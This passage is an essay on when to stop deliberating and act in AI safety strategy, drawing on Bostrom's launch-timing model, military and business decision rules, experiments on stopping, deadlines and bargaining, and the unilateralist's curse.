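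Slowing down too soon can also use up a chance to slow down later. *Slowing AI* argues that slowing now mostly doesn't conflict with slowing later, because a policy that slows AI now makes similar policies more likely in the future. A leading company's head start is the main exception. If the company uses its lead to be cautious this year, it won't have that lead when its models are more dangerous. A temporary ban on training runs above a certain size could also use up the lead, by holding back the leaders while others catch up.

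### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Whether more time is good depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

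In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with it, the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. If people would live only 60 more years with superintelligence, the limit would be 33%.

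The more useful version allows for delay. Safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate, while people keep dying at the usual rate, *m*₀ = 1/40 a year. After a successful launch the death rate falls to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If the risk shrinks at a continuous rate *k*, the best moment to launch is when it has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *k* is 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk falls to 19%. If it removes half each year, the launch should happen when the risk falls to 3.4%. Faster progress justifies waiting for a safer launch because each year of delay reduces the risk more. The table gives the best delay for several starting risks.

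| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These figures depend heavily on other variables. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay for a 50% risk that shrinks by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay returns to zero.

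Bostrom then separates the years before AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use its abilities. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and risk falls by 5% a year until then, 70% a year for the first few months afterward, and 25% a year for the next year. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause is about nine months, and if it is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best strategy in the model, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years.

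He also adds safety tests that can pass or fail. The best plan is then to launch early after good results and wait after bad ones, rather than to fix a date in advance. This is much like the stopping rules for a single plan.

Bostrom does not conclude that governments should impose a pause, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, and a pause that stops training but not progress in chips and algorithms could end in a sudden, more dangerous jump in capabilities. He sees fewer risks in a leading developer slowing down on its own, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that current leads last only months.

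The person-affecting view drew most of the criticism in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model leaves out things people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. He also expected others to quote the paper as vague support for speeding up AI. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view all things considered, and that it is one part of a more complex position. He added that concern for children favors later dates, while concern for aging parents favors earlier ones. Another critic said the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that voters and governments also put little weight on people who may live in future millennia.

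The choice of moral view affects the answer more than any other input. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would count the background risk of extinction and ignore ordinary deaths. If that risk were 0.1% a year and safety work removed 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, the launch should wait until the AI risk had fallen to about 1%. Starting from 50%, that would take about 38 years, compared with 9.4 in Bostrom's model. People who count ordinary deaths and people who count only extinction would therefore disagree about a long slowdown even if they agreed on every fact.

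Bostrom's model addresses when to launch, not when a strategist should stop studying. His decision-maker controls the launch and loses lives by waiting, whereas a policy group controls only its own endorsement and risks losing its chance to influence the law. In the five-year scenario, the best pauses at 20% or 50% risk are shorter than the SAFE AI Act's 18-month phase-in. A government that wanted such a pause would therefore have to start creating the power to order and supervise it before AGI arrived. This gives someone who accepts Bostrom's advice to slow down late a reason to commit early to a law that makes a late pause possible.

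## Military and business rules for deciding on incomplete information

Calculating a stopping threshold requires estimates that a planner under pressure may not have. Many military officers and company executives, who face similar pressure, use short rules about how much to know before acting. People in other fields also repeat these rules, often crediting the wrong source and leaving out the original conditions.

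### Where the rules come from

The U.S. Marine Corps first issued *Warfighting* in 1989, and General Charles Krulak oversaw the 1997 revision, MCDP 1 (Marinus, *Marine Corps Maneuver Warfare*). *Warfighting* tells officers that they "must not strive for certainty" before they act, because they would surrender the initiative and pass up opportunities. They should pick a promising plan with an acceptable degree of risk, and do so faster than the enemy, because the enemy is deciding too and the side that is consistently faster gains an advantage. People seldom repeat its caveat that Marines should not rush when time is not a limiting factor, as in deliberate planning.

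Sandboxx's *“Marine Corps Doctrinal Publication 1” offers great lessons* credits the manual with a "70% solution," the idea that a decision that is 70% correct now is better than a perfect one later. The manual's passage on decision-making does not contain that figure. The closest it comes is a saying usually credited to General George Patton, that "a good plan violently executed now" beats a perfect plan a week later. Think Insights' *Management Lessons From Marines* links the 70% figure to *Corps Business* (2000), journalist David Freedman's book on how Marines manage. The figure is best understood as a saying among Marines that Freedman made popular.

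Colin Powell, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and later became Secretary of State, gave his own rule in his 1995 autobiography, *My American Journey*. It is best known as Lesson 15 of his 1997 slide set, *A Leadership Primer*. The formula is "P=40 to 70," where P is "the probability of success" and the numbers are "the percentage of information acquired." Once the information is in that range, the advice is to "go with your gut." Powell reasoned that by the time a leader has enough facts to be certain, it is almost always too late.

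*A Leadership Primer* (Powell and Harari, 2021) credits the comments under each quotation to Oren Harari, a professor at the University of San Francisco. So the line "Procrastination in the name of reducing risk actually increases risk" is Harari's, though readers could easily take it for Powell's. Harari also included the primer as an appendix to *The Leadership Secrets of Colin Powell* (Harari, 2002).

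John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a strategist, influenced the Marines' manual. He presented his observe-orient-decide-act loop in *Patterns of Conflict*, a briefing he revised from 1976 to 1986, but never published it in a book or article. A pilot observes the opponent, orients by working out what the observations mean, decides, acts, and observes again. Boyd advised doing this at a faster tempo than the adversary, who would then be reacting to a situation that had already changed. His main example was the Korean War, where American F-86s beat MiG-15s that could climb faster and fly higher. He thought the F-86 pilots won because they could see more from the cockpit and switch maneuvers more quickly. Boyd gave most weight to orientation, though popular versions reduce the loop to speed, because a pilot who misreads the fight makes mistakes faster by going around the loop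 quickly.

The business version comes from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. In his letter to shareholders for 2016, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he advises making most decisions with "somewhere around 70% of the information you wish you had," and says that waiting for 90% usually means being slow. He was writing about large companies that decide well but too slowly. His reasoning assumes that the company quickly recognizes and corrects bad decisions, in which case being wrong may cost less than expected, while being slow is sure to be expensive. He gave no data for either percentage.

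### What "70 percent" can mean

Bezos's 70% is a share of the information a decision-maker would like to have. Sandboxx's 70% is closer to a chance of being right. Powell's formula is stated as a probability but then measured in information, so readers can take it either way.

Suppose a group has no idea whether a plan is good and could collect ten independent findings, each right 75% of the time. If 70% means the chance of being right, the group stops after one finding and is wrong 25% of the time. If 70% means a share of the information, the group collects seven findings, follows the majority, and is wrong 7% of the time. Collecting all ten would lower that only to 5%. Bezos's claim about waiting for 90% holds in this example because the last findings add little on average.

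But a share of information takes no account of what the findings were. The table shows the group's position after seven.

| Favorable and unfavorable findings | Confidence that the plan is good | Could the last three change the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 96% | No |
| 4 and 3 | 75% | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | 25% | Yes |
| 2 and 5 | 4% | No |

After a 5–2 split, even three unfavorable findings would leave the group evenly divided, so it should stop investigating. After a 4–3 split, acting now on the plan that gains or loses 100 is worth 50, and acting after three more findings would be worth 59. The group should wait for those findings if the window to act has more than an 84% chance of staying open until they arrive.

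The information version also requires knowing how much information exists. The ten findings were on a list, but the crucial considerations that bear on an AI law are not, so the policy group can't tell whether it has found 70% of them or 20%.

The probability version does not account for the stakes. If success and failure matter equally, acting at Powell's lower limit of 40% loses 20 on average on the ±100 scale. Acting at 40% makes sense only if success would do at least one and a half times as much good as failure would do harm, or if doing nothing is harmful too. A 40% chance may also be high if it means the chance of picking the best of five plans, since a random pick would be right 20% of the time. Powell's upper limit of 70% is too low for a plan whose failure would do three times as much harm as its success would do good, because that plan breaks even at 75%.

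In a letter to the San Mateo Daily Journal, a former Navy leadership instructor remembered the formula only as a chance of being right, and thought of it when considering surgery for a nodule that might be malignant. A patient could sensibly choose surgery even if the chance of cancer were well below 40%, since leaving a cancer in place is usually much worse than an unnecessary operation.

### Evidence from companies

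The best-known study of fast decisions does not support deciding on less information. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examined eight microcomputer firms using interviews with top executives, questionnaires and company records. The fast teams made a major decision, such as whether to launch a product or form an alliance, within about four months, while the slow teams mostly took a year or more.

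The fast teams used more information than the slow ones and considered more alternatives. Much of their information was about current operations, such as orders, inventory and cash, which they tracked constantly, so they already knew most of what they needed when a decision came up. The slow teams relied more on forecasts and long-range plans. Fast teams also compared several options at once, consulted one or two experienced advisers closely, and let the responsible executive decide if the team could not agree. Firms with fast teams performed better.

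Eight firms in one industry are enough to suggest a theory but not to test one. Speed may also be partly a result of success, if successful firms find it easier to decide quickly. These were product decisions in a market where firms soon learned from sales whether a choice had worked.

In 1991 William Judge and Alex Miller tested some of these ideas on 32 organizations in biotechnology, hospitals and textiles. In all three industries, organizations that considered more alternatives at once decided faster, which supports Eisenhardt. Faster decisions were associated with better financial results only in biotechnology, the fastest-changing of the three. Robert Baum and Stefan Wally (2003) followed the firms of 318 chief executives for four years and found that faster strategic decisions predicted later growth and profit. Their measure of speed relied on executives' own reports.

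In *The Speed Trap* (2002), Leslie Perlow and colleagues describe a danger of deciding quickly, which they found through long observation of an internet start-up. Each fast decision committed the company to something that required another fast decision, and its managers came to feel they had no time to question the pace.

For the policy group, the most useful habit Eisenhardt describes is following events before a decision is due. A staff member who tracks the three bills, the state audits and AI incidents every week will need less study time when a senator asks for an opinion. But the group has no measure of whether testing works that is comparable to a company's sales figures, so it can follow the politics more closely than the effectiveness of testing.

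### Evidence from fire commanders and army staffs

In the mid-1980s, Gary Klein and colleagues studied how people decide when they have almost no time by interviewing 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. They identified 156 decisions. In about 80% of them, the commanders did not compare options, though Klein had expected them to compare at least two. They recognized the situation as a familiar type, thought of a response that usually worked, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

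These accounts were given after the event, and people may not remember how they chose. They also describe how experts decide without showing that a different method would have done worse. In 2012 Jerad Moxley and colleagues asked chess players to think aloud, and compared the first move each player mentioned with the move they chose after more thought. The later choice was stronger on average, for experts as well as weaker players.

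In 2009 Klein wrote a paper with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for research on errors of judgment. They agreed that a person's intuition deserves trust only if the situations have regular patterns and the person has had long practice with feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasters don't.

Army research supports a similar conclusion. *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (Fallesen, 1993) reviewed studies of commanders and their staffs since 1973. Army doctrine told staffs to develop several plans, compare them and avoid choosing early. Staffs that considered plans one at a time and settled earlier did as well or better. But spending more time acquiring and understanding information was also associated with success in simulated battles, so these staffs saved time on comparing options. Better planners also looked for ways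 their plans could go wrong. Fallesen recommended removing the advice against early decisions.

A Senate staffer who has watched hundreds of bills succeed or fail may have sound instincts about whether a testing law can pass, but nobody has comparable experience of whether such a law would make advanced AI safer.

### Powell's presentation on Iraq

In February 2003 Powell presented American intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to the UN Security Council. The weapons turned out not to exist (WGBH, 2012). Powell said he had "every assurance from the intelligence community" that the information was correct (LAist).

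UN inspectors were in Iraq at the time, and on March 7 their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months. The invasion began on March 20. Waiting would have meant keeping a large army in the region into the summer, but the inspections were producing information on the question in dispute, and an invasion cannot be undone.

Neither version of a 70% rule would have stopped this decision. Officials had plenty of reports and put the chance that Iraq had the weapons well above 70%. The reports were less independent and less reliable than they looked, and some of the most vivid claims came from a single Iraqi defector whom American officers had hardly questioned. Counting reports treats repeated claims as new information, and an overconfident decider will reach a confidence threshold too soon.

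The case is a limited test because the president decided to invade, and weapons were not the only motive. It also stands out because it went badly, so it can't show how often acting on partial information works.

### Conditions that AI safety strategy lacks

These rules assume that results come back quickly, that similar decisions recur, that people can correct their errors, and that an opponent gains from delay. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Planning Effectively* states the last assumption explicitly, describing war as a "time-competitive, interactive clash."

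Some AI safety work meets these conditions. When a company finds a way around its model's safeguards, it can quickly see whether a fix works and replace a bad one, while attackers can exploit any delay. Anthropic, for example, returned Fable 5 to service 18 days after its June suspension. Acting on 70% of the desired information is sensible in such cases, and also for small grants if the funder checks the results.

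Jeff Bezos recommends making most decisions with about 70% of the information you wish you had, because people can easily correct their mistakes. That reason does not apply to a law requiring AI testing. Congress may pass one such law in a decade, its main effect may not be visible before dangerous AI arrives, and repealing it is difficult. However, the last part of an investigation still often adds little, and a group can check whether this is true of its own work by looking at how much recent findings changed its confidence.

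The opponent is harder to judge. Leading the Future, the fund that opposes strict AI laws, may gain if advocates hesitate, because existing law suits it. But the policy group is mainly uncertain whether the proposed law would help, and moving faster than an opponent would not resolve that. The group also had better bills after waiting from June to December.

Boyd's advice to act faster than the opponent can do harm when AI companies apply it to each other. If both speed up, neither gains an advantage and both have less time to test their models. A commander also wants the enemy confused and reacting late, while someone trying to prevent an AI disaster usually wants rival companies and governments to understand the situation well. Boyd's emphasis on orientation is more useful here. A group should keep asking whether its picture of the situation is still right, especially after a forecast changes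 as much as the AI Futures Project's did in November.

### Dividing the time that is left

Army commanders, like AI policymakers, also have to leave other people time to carry out their decisions. The 1997 edition of the U.S. Army's *FM 101-5*, a manual on staff work, tells a commander to leave subordinate units "a minimum of two-thirds of available time" for their own planning and preparation, and to use the rest for the commander's and staff's work. The 1984 edition already included a guide to planning time, so the idea may be older.

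The Army still teaches the rule. In *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, Perez (2025) gives the example of a company commander who has three hours before moving out and must finish the plan in one, and adds that having only a few hours is no excuse for ignoring the rule.

Others have found the one-third/two-thirds rule too crude. In *The Major's Guide to Hurting Soldiers* (Coffman, 2018), an Army general writes that the rule is really for short-notice planning. Hanley and Riley watched brigades at a training center try to fit four levels of planning into 24 hours, and concluded in *Battle Rhythm* that the rule "does not work." If a brigade gets a mission at 6 a.m. for 6 a.m. the next day, and the brigade, battalion and company each keep a third of the time they receive, the platoon leader gets the order just before 11 p.m. and has about seven hours to prepare, all at night.

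Hanley and Riley recommend working backward from the lowest level. Platoons and companies need about four hours each, so a company should have its orders by noon, and its platoons should have theirs by 4 p.m. Higher headquarters have to finish their own planning before noon. Hanley and Riley also found that missions ordered for immediate execution often ended disastrously, because soldiers had no time to rehearse or check equipment.

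AI policy has a similar chain, in which advocates and legislators decide, then an agency writes rules, and auditors and companies carry them out. The table applies both methods to the SAFE AI Act's 18-month phase-in, counting from early December 2026.

| Window closes at the end of | Time left | Time to study and pass the law, one-third rule | Time to study and pass the law, working backward |
|---|---|---|---|
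| 2027 | 13 months | 4 months | None, already 5 months late |
| 2028 | 25 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 2031 | 61 months | 20 months | 43 months |

The two methods nearly agree for 2028, but only by coincidence. For 2027, the one-third rule would leave the agency and auditors about half the time they need, and a group following it would not notice that the plan was already too late. For 2031, it would end useful study almost two years early. The rule also needs a known closing date, so it doesn't work with a constant hazard rate, which gives no fixed period to divide.

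The two-thirds fraction does not transfer well, but the rule is still useful for stopping the people at the top from using up time that others need. When planners know the lead times, they should work backward from the deadline. When they don't, reserving two-thirds of the time for others is a reasonable first guess, which they should replace as soon as someone asks the agency or the auditors how long their part takes.

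A related Army practice, the warning order, may be more useful. As soon as a mission arrives, the commander sends subordinates a short notice of the type of operation, the general location and the first timeline, so they can start planning before the full order exists. The policy group could tell auditing firms now that it expects to back some form of mandatory testing, and ask them to estimate how many evaluators they would need to train. If the window closes at the end of 2028 and early preparation cuts the phase-in from 18 months to 12, the last useful date for passing the law would move from June to December 2027. The group would commit itself to little, because it would not be choosing among the bills.

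### Sorting decisions by whether they can be undone

Bezos's other rule, from his letter for 2015 (covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure*, 2016), is to match the speed of a decision to how reversible it is. Type 1 decisions are "one-way doors," consequential and nearly impossible to reverse, and he advised making them "methodically, carefully, slowly, with great deliberation and consultation" (quoted in Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett’s?*). Type 2 decisions are two-way doors, which can be reversed, and he wanted small groups to make them quickly. His reason, quoted by Business Insider, was that growing organizations tend to use the slow process on reversible decisions too, which makes them slow, too averse to risk and less inventive.

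Gupta (2017) summarized the rule in Fortune as "Any decision can be undone," which leaves out the irreversible decisions that Bezos thought needed the most care. Bezos also acknowledged survivorship bias in a footnote. Companies that routinely make irreversible decisions by the quick process go out of business before they grow large, so a large company is more likely to use the slow process for reversible decisions.

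The rule saves time for the policy group, which has about twelve weeks until March 1. Suppose the group also has ten small, reversible decisions to make, such as which hearings to attend and which briefings to write, and its full review process would take a week for each. Making each decision in a day would free eight weeks for choosing among the bills.

The rule to make irreversible decisions slowly doesn't account for deadlines. If such a decision needs a year of deliberation and the last useful start date is six months away, taking the full year means missing that date. The group needs a threshold for committing that accounts for the time available, since not acting can also be irreversible.

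The rule also assumes that somebody will notice a mistake. In the earlier example, acting now on the ±100 plan was worth 20, and being able to cancel most of it after an unfavorable study raised the value to 32. If the chance of getting such a study is only one in four, the value falls to 23. A reversible decision deserves nearly as much care as an irreversible one if people will probably never learn that they should reverse it.

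Bezos could leave this out because Amazon's customers soon reveal most of its mistakes. An AI strategist has to ask both questions.

| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Would a mistake show within months? | How to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grant to a training program | Yes | Yes | Quickly |
| Large, long-term backing for a research agenda | Mostly | Rarely | Set a review date and ask outsiders to judge |
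| Endorsing one of the three bills | Partly | No | Use the calculated threshold |
| Publishing a dangerous model's weights | No | Perhaps, but too late | Only with very high confidence |

Sorting decisions by how easily they can be reversed applies to AI safety better than any of the percentages do, but a decision can become harder to reverse while a group is still deciding. The policy group could withdraw an endorsement in January with little harm. Once a senator has used the endorsement to win votes, withdrawing it would damage the group's reputation and might not change the law.

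## How people and groups misjudge when to stop

The policy group now has thresholds, a closing date and a way to sort its decisions, but its members still have to act on them. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people decide when to stop, often in games where the experimenter can calculate the best moment. Players stop too early in some games and too late in others, and groups also make mistakes that their members would not make alone.

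### Settling too soon

Many experiments on early stopping use the secretary problem, the hiring puzzle behind the 37% rule. In Seale and Rapoport's *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks* (1997), players who were told only how each candidate ranked against the earlier ones tended to stop too soon. Their behavior came closer to the best strategy when Seale and Rapoport assumed a small search cost of 1%, so some players may have stopped because they found searching tiresome. Players in similar games also overrate early candidates and give too little thought to those still to come.

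In Hsiao and Kemp's *The effect of incentive structure on search in the secretary problem* (2020), 178 students each played ten rounds with up to 20 price offers per round. Some students earned a commission on every price they accepted, some earned money only when they picked the highest offer in a round, and the rest received a flat fee. The 37% rule, which here means passing over the first seven offers, would have stopped at offer 13.6 on average. The students stopped earlier, at an average of 7.6 to 10.1 depending on the version. Those who earned money only for the highest offer searched longest and found it in 2.7 of the ten rounds, compared with 2.0 for those on commission and 1.6 for those on a flat fee. The 37% rule would have found it in four.

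Stopping early did little harm to the students on commission, because the average price hardly depends on where a player stops. Students who imagined selling houses stopped earlier than students who saw only numbers, and got slightly higher prices. Similarly, a group that would be content with a good law loses little by settling before it has seen every draft. The group's bigger risk, which the game doesn't include, is overlooking an argument that the law does harm.

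Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning When to Stop Searching*, ran a much larger version online, in which 6,537 people played 48,336 games. Players opened boxes of money one at a time and tried to stop at the largest amount. In their first game, they stopped about a quarter of the time at amounts where they should have kept going, and at most three-quarters of the time at amounts where they should always have stopped. After a few games, their win rate was within 5 to 10 percentage points of the best possible rate of about 60%.

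The players improved even though the feedback was often misleading. Someone who searched too long might win anyway, and would then be more likely to search too long in the next game. By the fifth game this effect had disappeared.

The policy group is like a first-time player, because laws on testing come up too rarely to give it practice. It could practice on questions that resolve within months, such as whether a committee will hold a hearing by a certain date. That would give it a better sense of how much evidence it needs for such questions, though the skill may not carry over to judging whether a law does good.

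### Misjudging how much time is left

In 2014 Robert Wilson and colleagues designed the Horizon Task to test whether people explore more when they have more chances to use what they learn. Players choose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The experimenters dictate the first four plays, so that a player sees either two results from each machine or three from one and one from the other. The player then makes either one or six free choices.

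Wilson's players adjusted in the right direction. With six choices left, they more often tried the machine they knew less about and also chose more randomly, picking the machine with the lower average more often. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) explains that such random choices can be nearly optimal if people make the right number of them.

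Later researchers used the task to compare people. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (2020) reports that people who care less about future rewards are less inclined to try the lesser-known machine. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (2025) reports that older adults explore less at random. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* (2025) finds no link between exploration and personality, so a personality test would not help a funder choose staff who explore well.

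The Horizon Task mainly measures how a player's choices change between short and long games, which doesn't show whether the player explored the right amount. Players also know how many choices remain, whereas an AI safety funder has to guess how much time is left. In the earlier example, trying a new research agenda gained 1.7 useful results with ten years left and lost 0.1 with one year left. A funder who wrongly believes that only one year is left therefore stands to lose far more than one who wrongly believes that ten are left. A team that has stopped trying anything new because "there's no time" should check which forecast it is relying on.

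### Last-minute agreements

Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker (1988) had pairs of people bargain under a time limit, and many of the agreements came just before it expired. This pattern, the deadline effect, held across experiments that differed in other respects. It also appears outside the laboratory. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled during the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial.

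Gneezy and colleagues also tested how a deadline affects who gains. One player offered another a share of 25 tokens and, after each refusal, had to raise the offer or end the game with neither player earning anything. The average accepted offer was 13.3 tokens without a deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute limit and 10.5 with a one-minute limit. A deadline lets the player making the offers wait until the last seconds and present a final one. Pairs failed to agree in 13% of games without a deadline, 20% with the three-minute limit and 22% with the one-minute limit.

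Experimenters at Bilkent University in Turkey found a larger rise in failures when both sides had a reasonable claim. They asked 180 pairs of students to divide a salary budget, after a quiz that gave the better performer an argument for two-thirds and the other an argument for half. When pairs had ten minutes, 4.5% failed to agree, compared with 31% at 90 seconds and 38% at 45 seconds. Even the most hurried pairs exchanged several offers, so slow typing doesn't fully explain the failures. Time pressure increased failures most when the opening offers were far apart.

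In most of the experiments that Alice Stuhlmacher and colleagues reviewed in 1998, by contrast, time pressure made negotiators concede more. The Bilkent result probably applies best to disputes in which each side thinks it is entitled to more than the other will give.

Treaty talks and legislative sessions are much bigger negotiations than these games, with voters and parties behind each negotiator, so applying the games' results to them is an inference. If it holds, a bill that seems stuck for most of a session may still pass at the end. Passing late is a problem for a law with a long phase-in. The next Congress runs until January 2029, and if it passed the SAFE AI Act in its last month, the main measures would not take effect until mid-2030. Supporters who need them sooner should look for an earlier deadline, for example by attaching the bill to the annual defense authorization act, which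 Congress usually finishes in December.

A deadline puts pressure only on people who lose something if they miss it. In these experiments, both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, but companies and politicians who prefer no AI law lose nothing when Congress adjourns without passing one. Governments also face no penalty if they miss the December 31 deadline in the red lines call. A summit date may put more pressure on leaders who have promised a result, but the Bilkent experiment suggests that a tight date is risky while the parties' positions are far apart. The United States and China would do better to narrow their differences over inspections before setting a date to sign.

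The policy group may also face deadlines that other people invent. *Ultimatum Deadlines* reports an experiment in which people making an offer tended to give the other side too little time to reply. It recommends that people who are unsure of the other side's situation allow more time. If a coalition demands an endorsement by Friday, the group can reasonably ask for another two weeks.

### What time pressure does to a group's thinking

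In 1983 Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund had students judge a job applicant, giving some the good information first and others the bad first. Students under time pressure gave more weight to whatever came first. The effect was weaker when they expected others to evaluate their judgment.

Janice Kelly and Steven Karau (1999) asked groups of three to choose between drugs that a company might market. Time pressure sometimes improved the decision and sometimes worsened it, depending partly on what the members had preferred before they met. A hurried group does well if its first impression is right, but has less chance to discover that it is wrong. The policy group can reduce this risk by having each member write down a confidence figure and the best argument against the law before the meeting. If everyone's figure is close to what the director said in the autumn, the members may not have formed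 their opinions independently.

A group can also delay when its members want the same thing. *Time to Decide* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2011) analyzes this in a theoretical model, without testing real groups. While the deadline is far away, uninformed members leave the research to one another. When it is close, members who have learned something keep it to themselves so that the others will go on searching. A manager can check whether members are leaving the research to one another by asking who is doing the next piece of it. If nobody can say, the group is waiting without learning.

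### Studying for too long

Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) asked students to imagine that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap vacation in Hawaii. Of those told to imagine they had passed, 54% bought it, as did 57% of those told to imagine they had failed. When the result was still two days away, only 32% bought it, and 61% chose to pay $5 to keep the offer open until they knew. Most of them were paying for news that probably would not have changed their choice. A replication by Ignazio Ziano and colleagues, published in 2021, found the same pattern for this problem.

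Waiting can also make information seem more important than it is. In experiments published in 1998, Anthony Bastardi and Eldar Shafir found that people who had chosen to wait for a fact often let it sway a decision that it would not have affected if they had known it from the start. A group that commissions a report may therefore feel obliged to act on it. Before ordering one, the group should write down what it would do after each possible finding. If the answers are all the same, it should not order the report.

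Fear of blame may add to the delay. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about vaccinating a child against a disease that kills 10 children in 10,000. Many refused a vaccine that would itself kill fewer than 10, apparently because they would feel more responsible for causing a death than for failing to prevent one. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb disputed this in 2003 after finding little sign of such a bias in their own experiments.

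Even without such a bias, a strategist has a reason to let a deadline pass. If a law turns out badly, journalists can quote the group's endorsement, but hardly anyone keeps a list of the good bills it failed to support. The group could keep that list itself, recording each quarter which opportunities had passed and whether it would have taken them given what it knew at the time.

### When the most optimistic group acts first

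Some actions need only one willing group. Any laboratory that discovers a dangerous technique can publish it, and any company that owns a model can release its weights. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such actions happen too often even if everyone involved is altruistic and unbiased.

Suppose a plan's true value is −1 and each group's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single group would think the plan was good 16% of the time. If four groups judge separately, the chance that at least one thinks so is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. If any group can act alone, the one with the highest estimate decides for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues give the real example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so before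 him, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

A group can correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to the others. In a version of the problem where good and bad plans are equally common, a group acting alone should go ahead whenever its estimate of the plan's value is above zero, which corresponds to 50% confidence that the plan is good. With two groups, each should require an estimate above 0.54, or 65% confidence. With four, each should require an estimate above 1, or 76% confidence. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related argument that people who allow for the curse largely escape it.

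When the group can talk to the others, it should ask why they have held back. Suppose it is 75% confident in a plan, and another group, whose judgment is also right 75% of the time, has studied the plan and declined it. That refusal should lower the first group's confidence to 50%. But if there is an even chance that the other group never considered the plan, its inaction is much weaker evidence, and the first group's confidence should fall only to 68%. The first group can call the other to find out whether it considered the plan.

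The curse also works in reverse when every party has to agree. Suppose a treaty's true value is +1 and any of five governments can block it. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the treaty harmful, the chance that at least one refuses is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example, although some of those reflect national interest rather than honest error. A bill in Congress suffers less from the curse because no single group can pass it, and in their model a majority vote among five agents does almost as well as perfect knowledge. The policy group therefore risks less by being first to endorse a bill than a laboratory does by being first to publish a dangerous result.

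"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that people who could each act alone become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. It summarizes one version of this principle as "comply in action, defy in thought." American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped their recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety together at the Asilomar conference the next year.

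*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online post, objects that people already defer too much. It names Harriet Tubman, Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov as people who did good by acting against the majority. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that the principle might not have improved history, but suggested that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. One commenter replied that the benefits of acting alone hold only until a technology with irreversible effects appears. Irreversibility seems the right place to draw the line. A researcher should be free to argue an unpopular view, and a funder free to back an odd project with a small grant, but anyone about to publish a dangerous model should give a lot of weight to others' refusals to do so.

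AI companies may face a similar problem with a different cause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers racing to build advanced AI, and finds that a developer that trusts its own safety work more than a rival's becomes more willing to race as its fear of catastrophe grows. The paper links this to the unilateralist's curse, but averaging the developers' estimates of the danger would not end the race, because each would still trust its own safety work more than the other's.

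### Signs and guards

The table gives a warning sign and a guard for each error, and says how far anyone has tested the guard.

| Error | Sign to watch for | Guard | Evidence for the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling too soon | Nobody can name a finding that would reverse the plan | A written list of such findings | Tested in a simulated business decision |
| Studying too long | Each report ends by asking for another | A written stop date | Tested on students' work |
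| Letting a chance expire | Meetings end with "not yet" | A default action if nobody decides | Tested for pension saving, not for strategy |
| Leaving the work to others | Nobody knows who will act next | A named decider | Observed in companies, not tested |
| Sticking with a failing plan | Its original backers judge its results | A review date and an outside reviewer | Partly tested |
| Acting alone on a mistake | Nobody has asked why others held back | Calls to those groups, or a vote | Calculations only |

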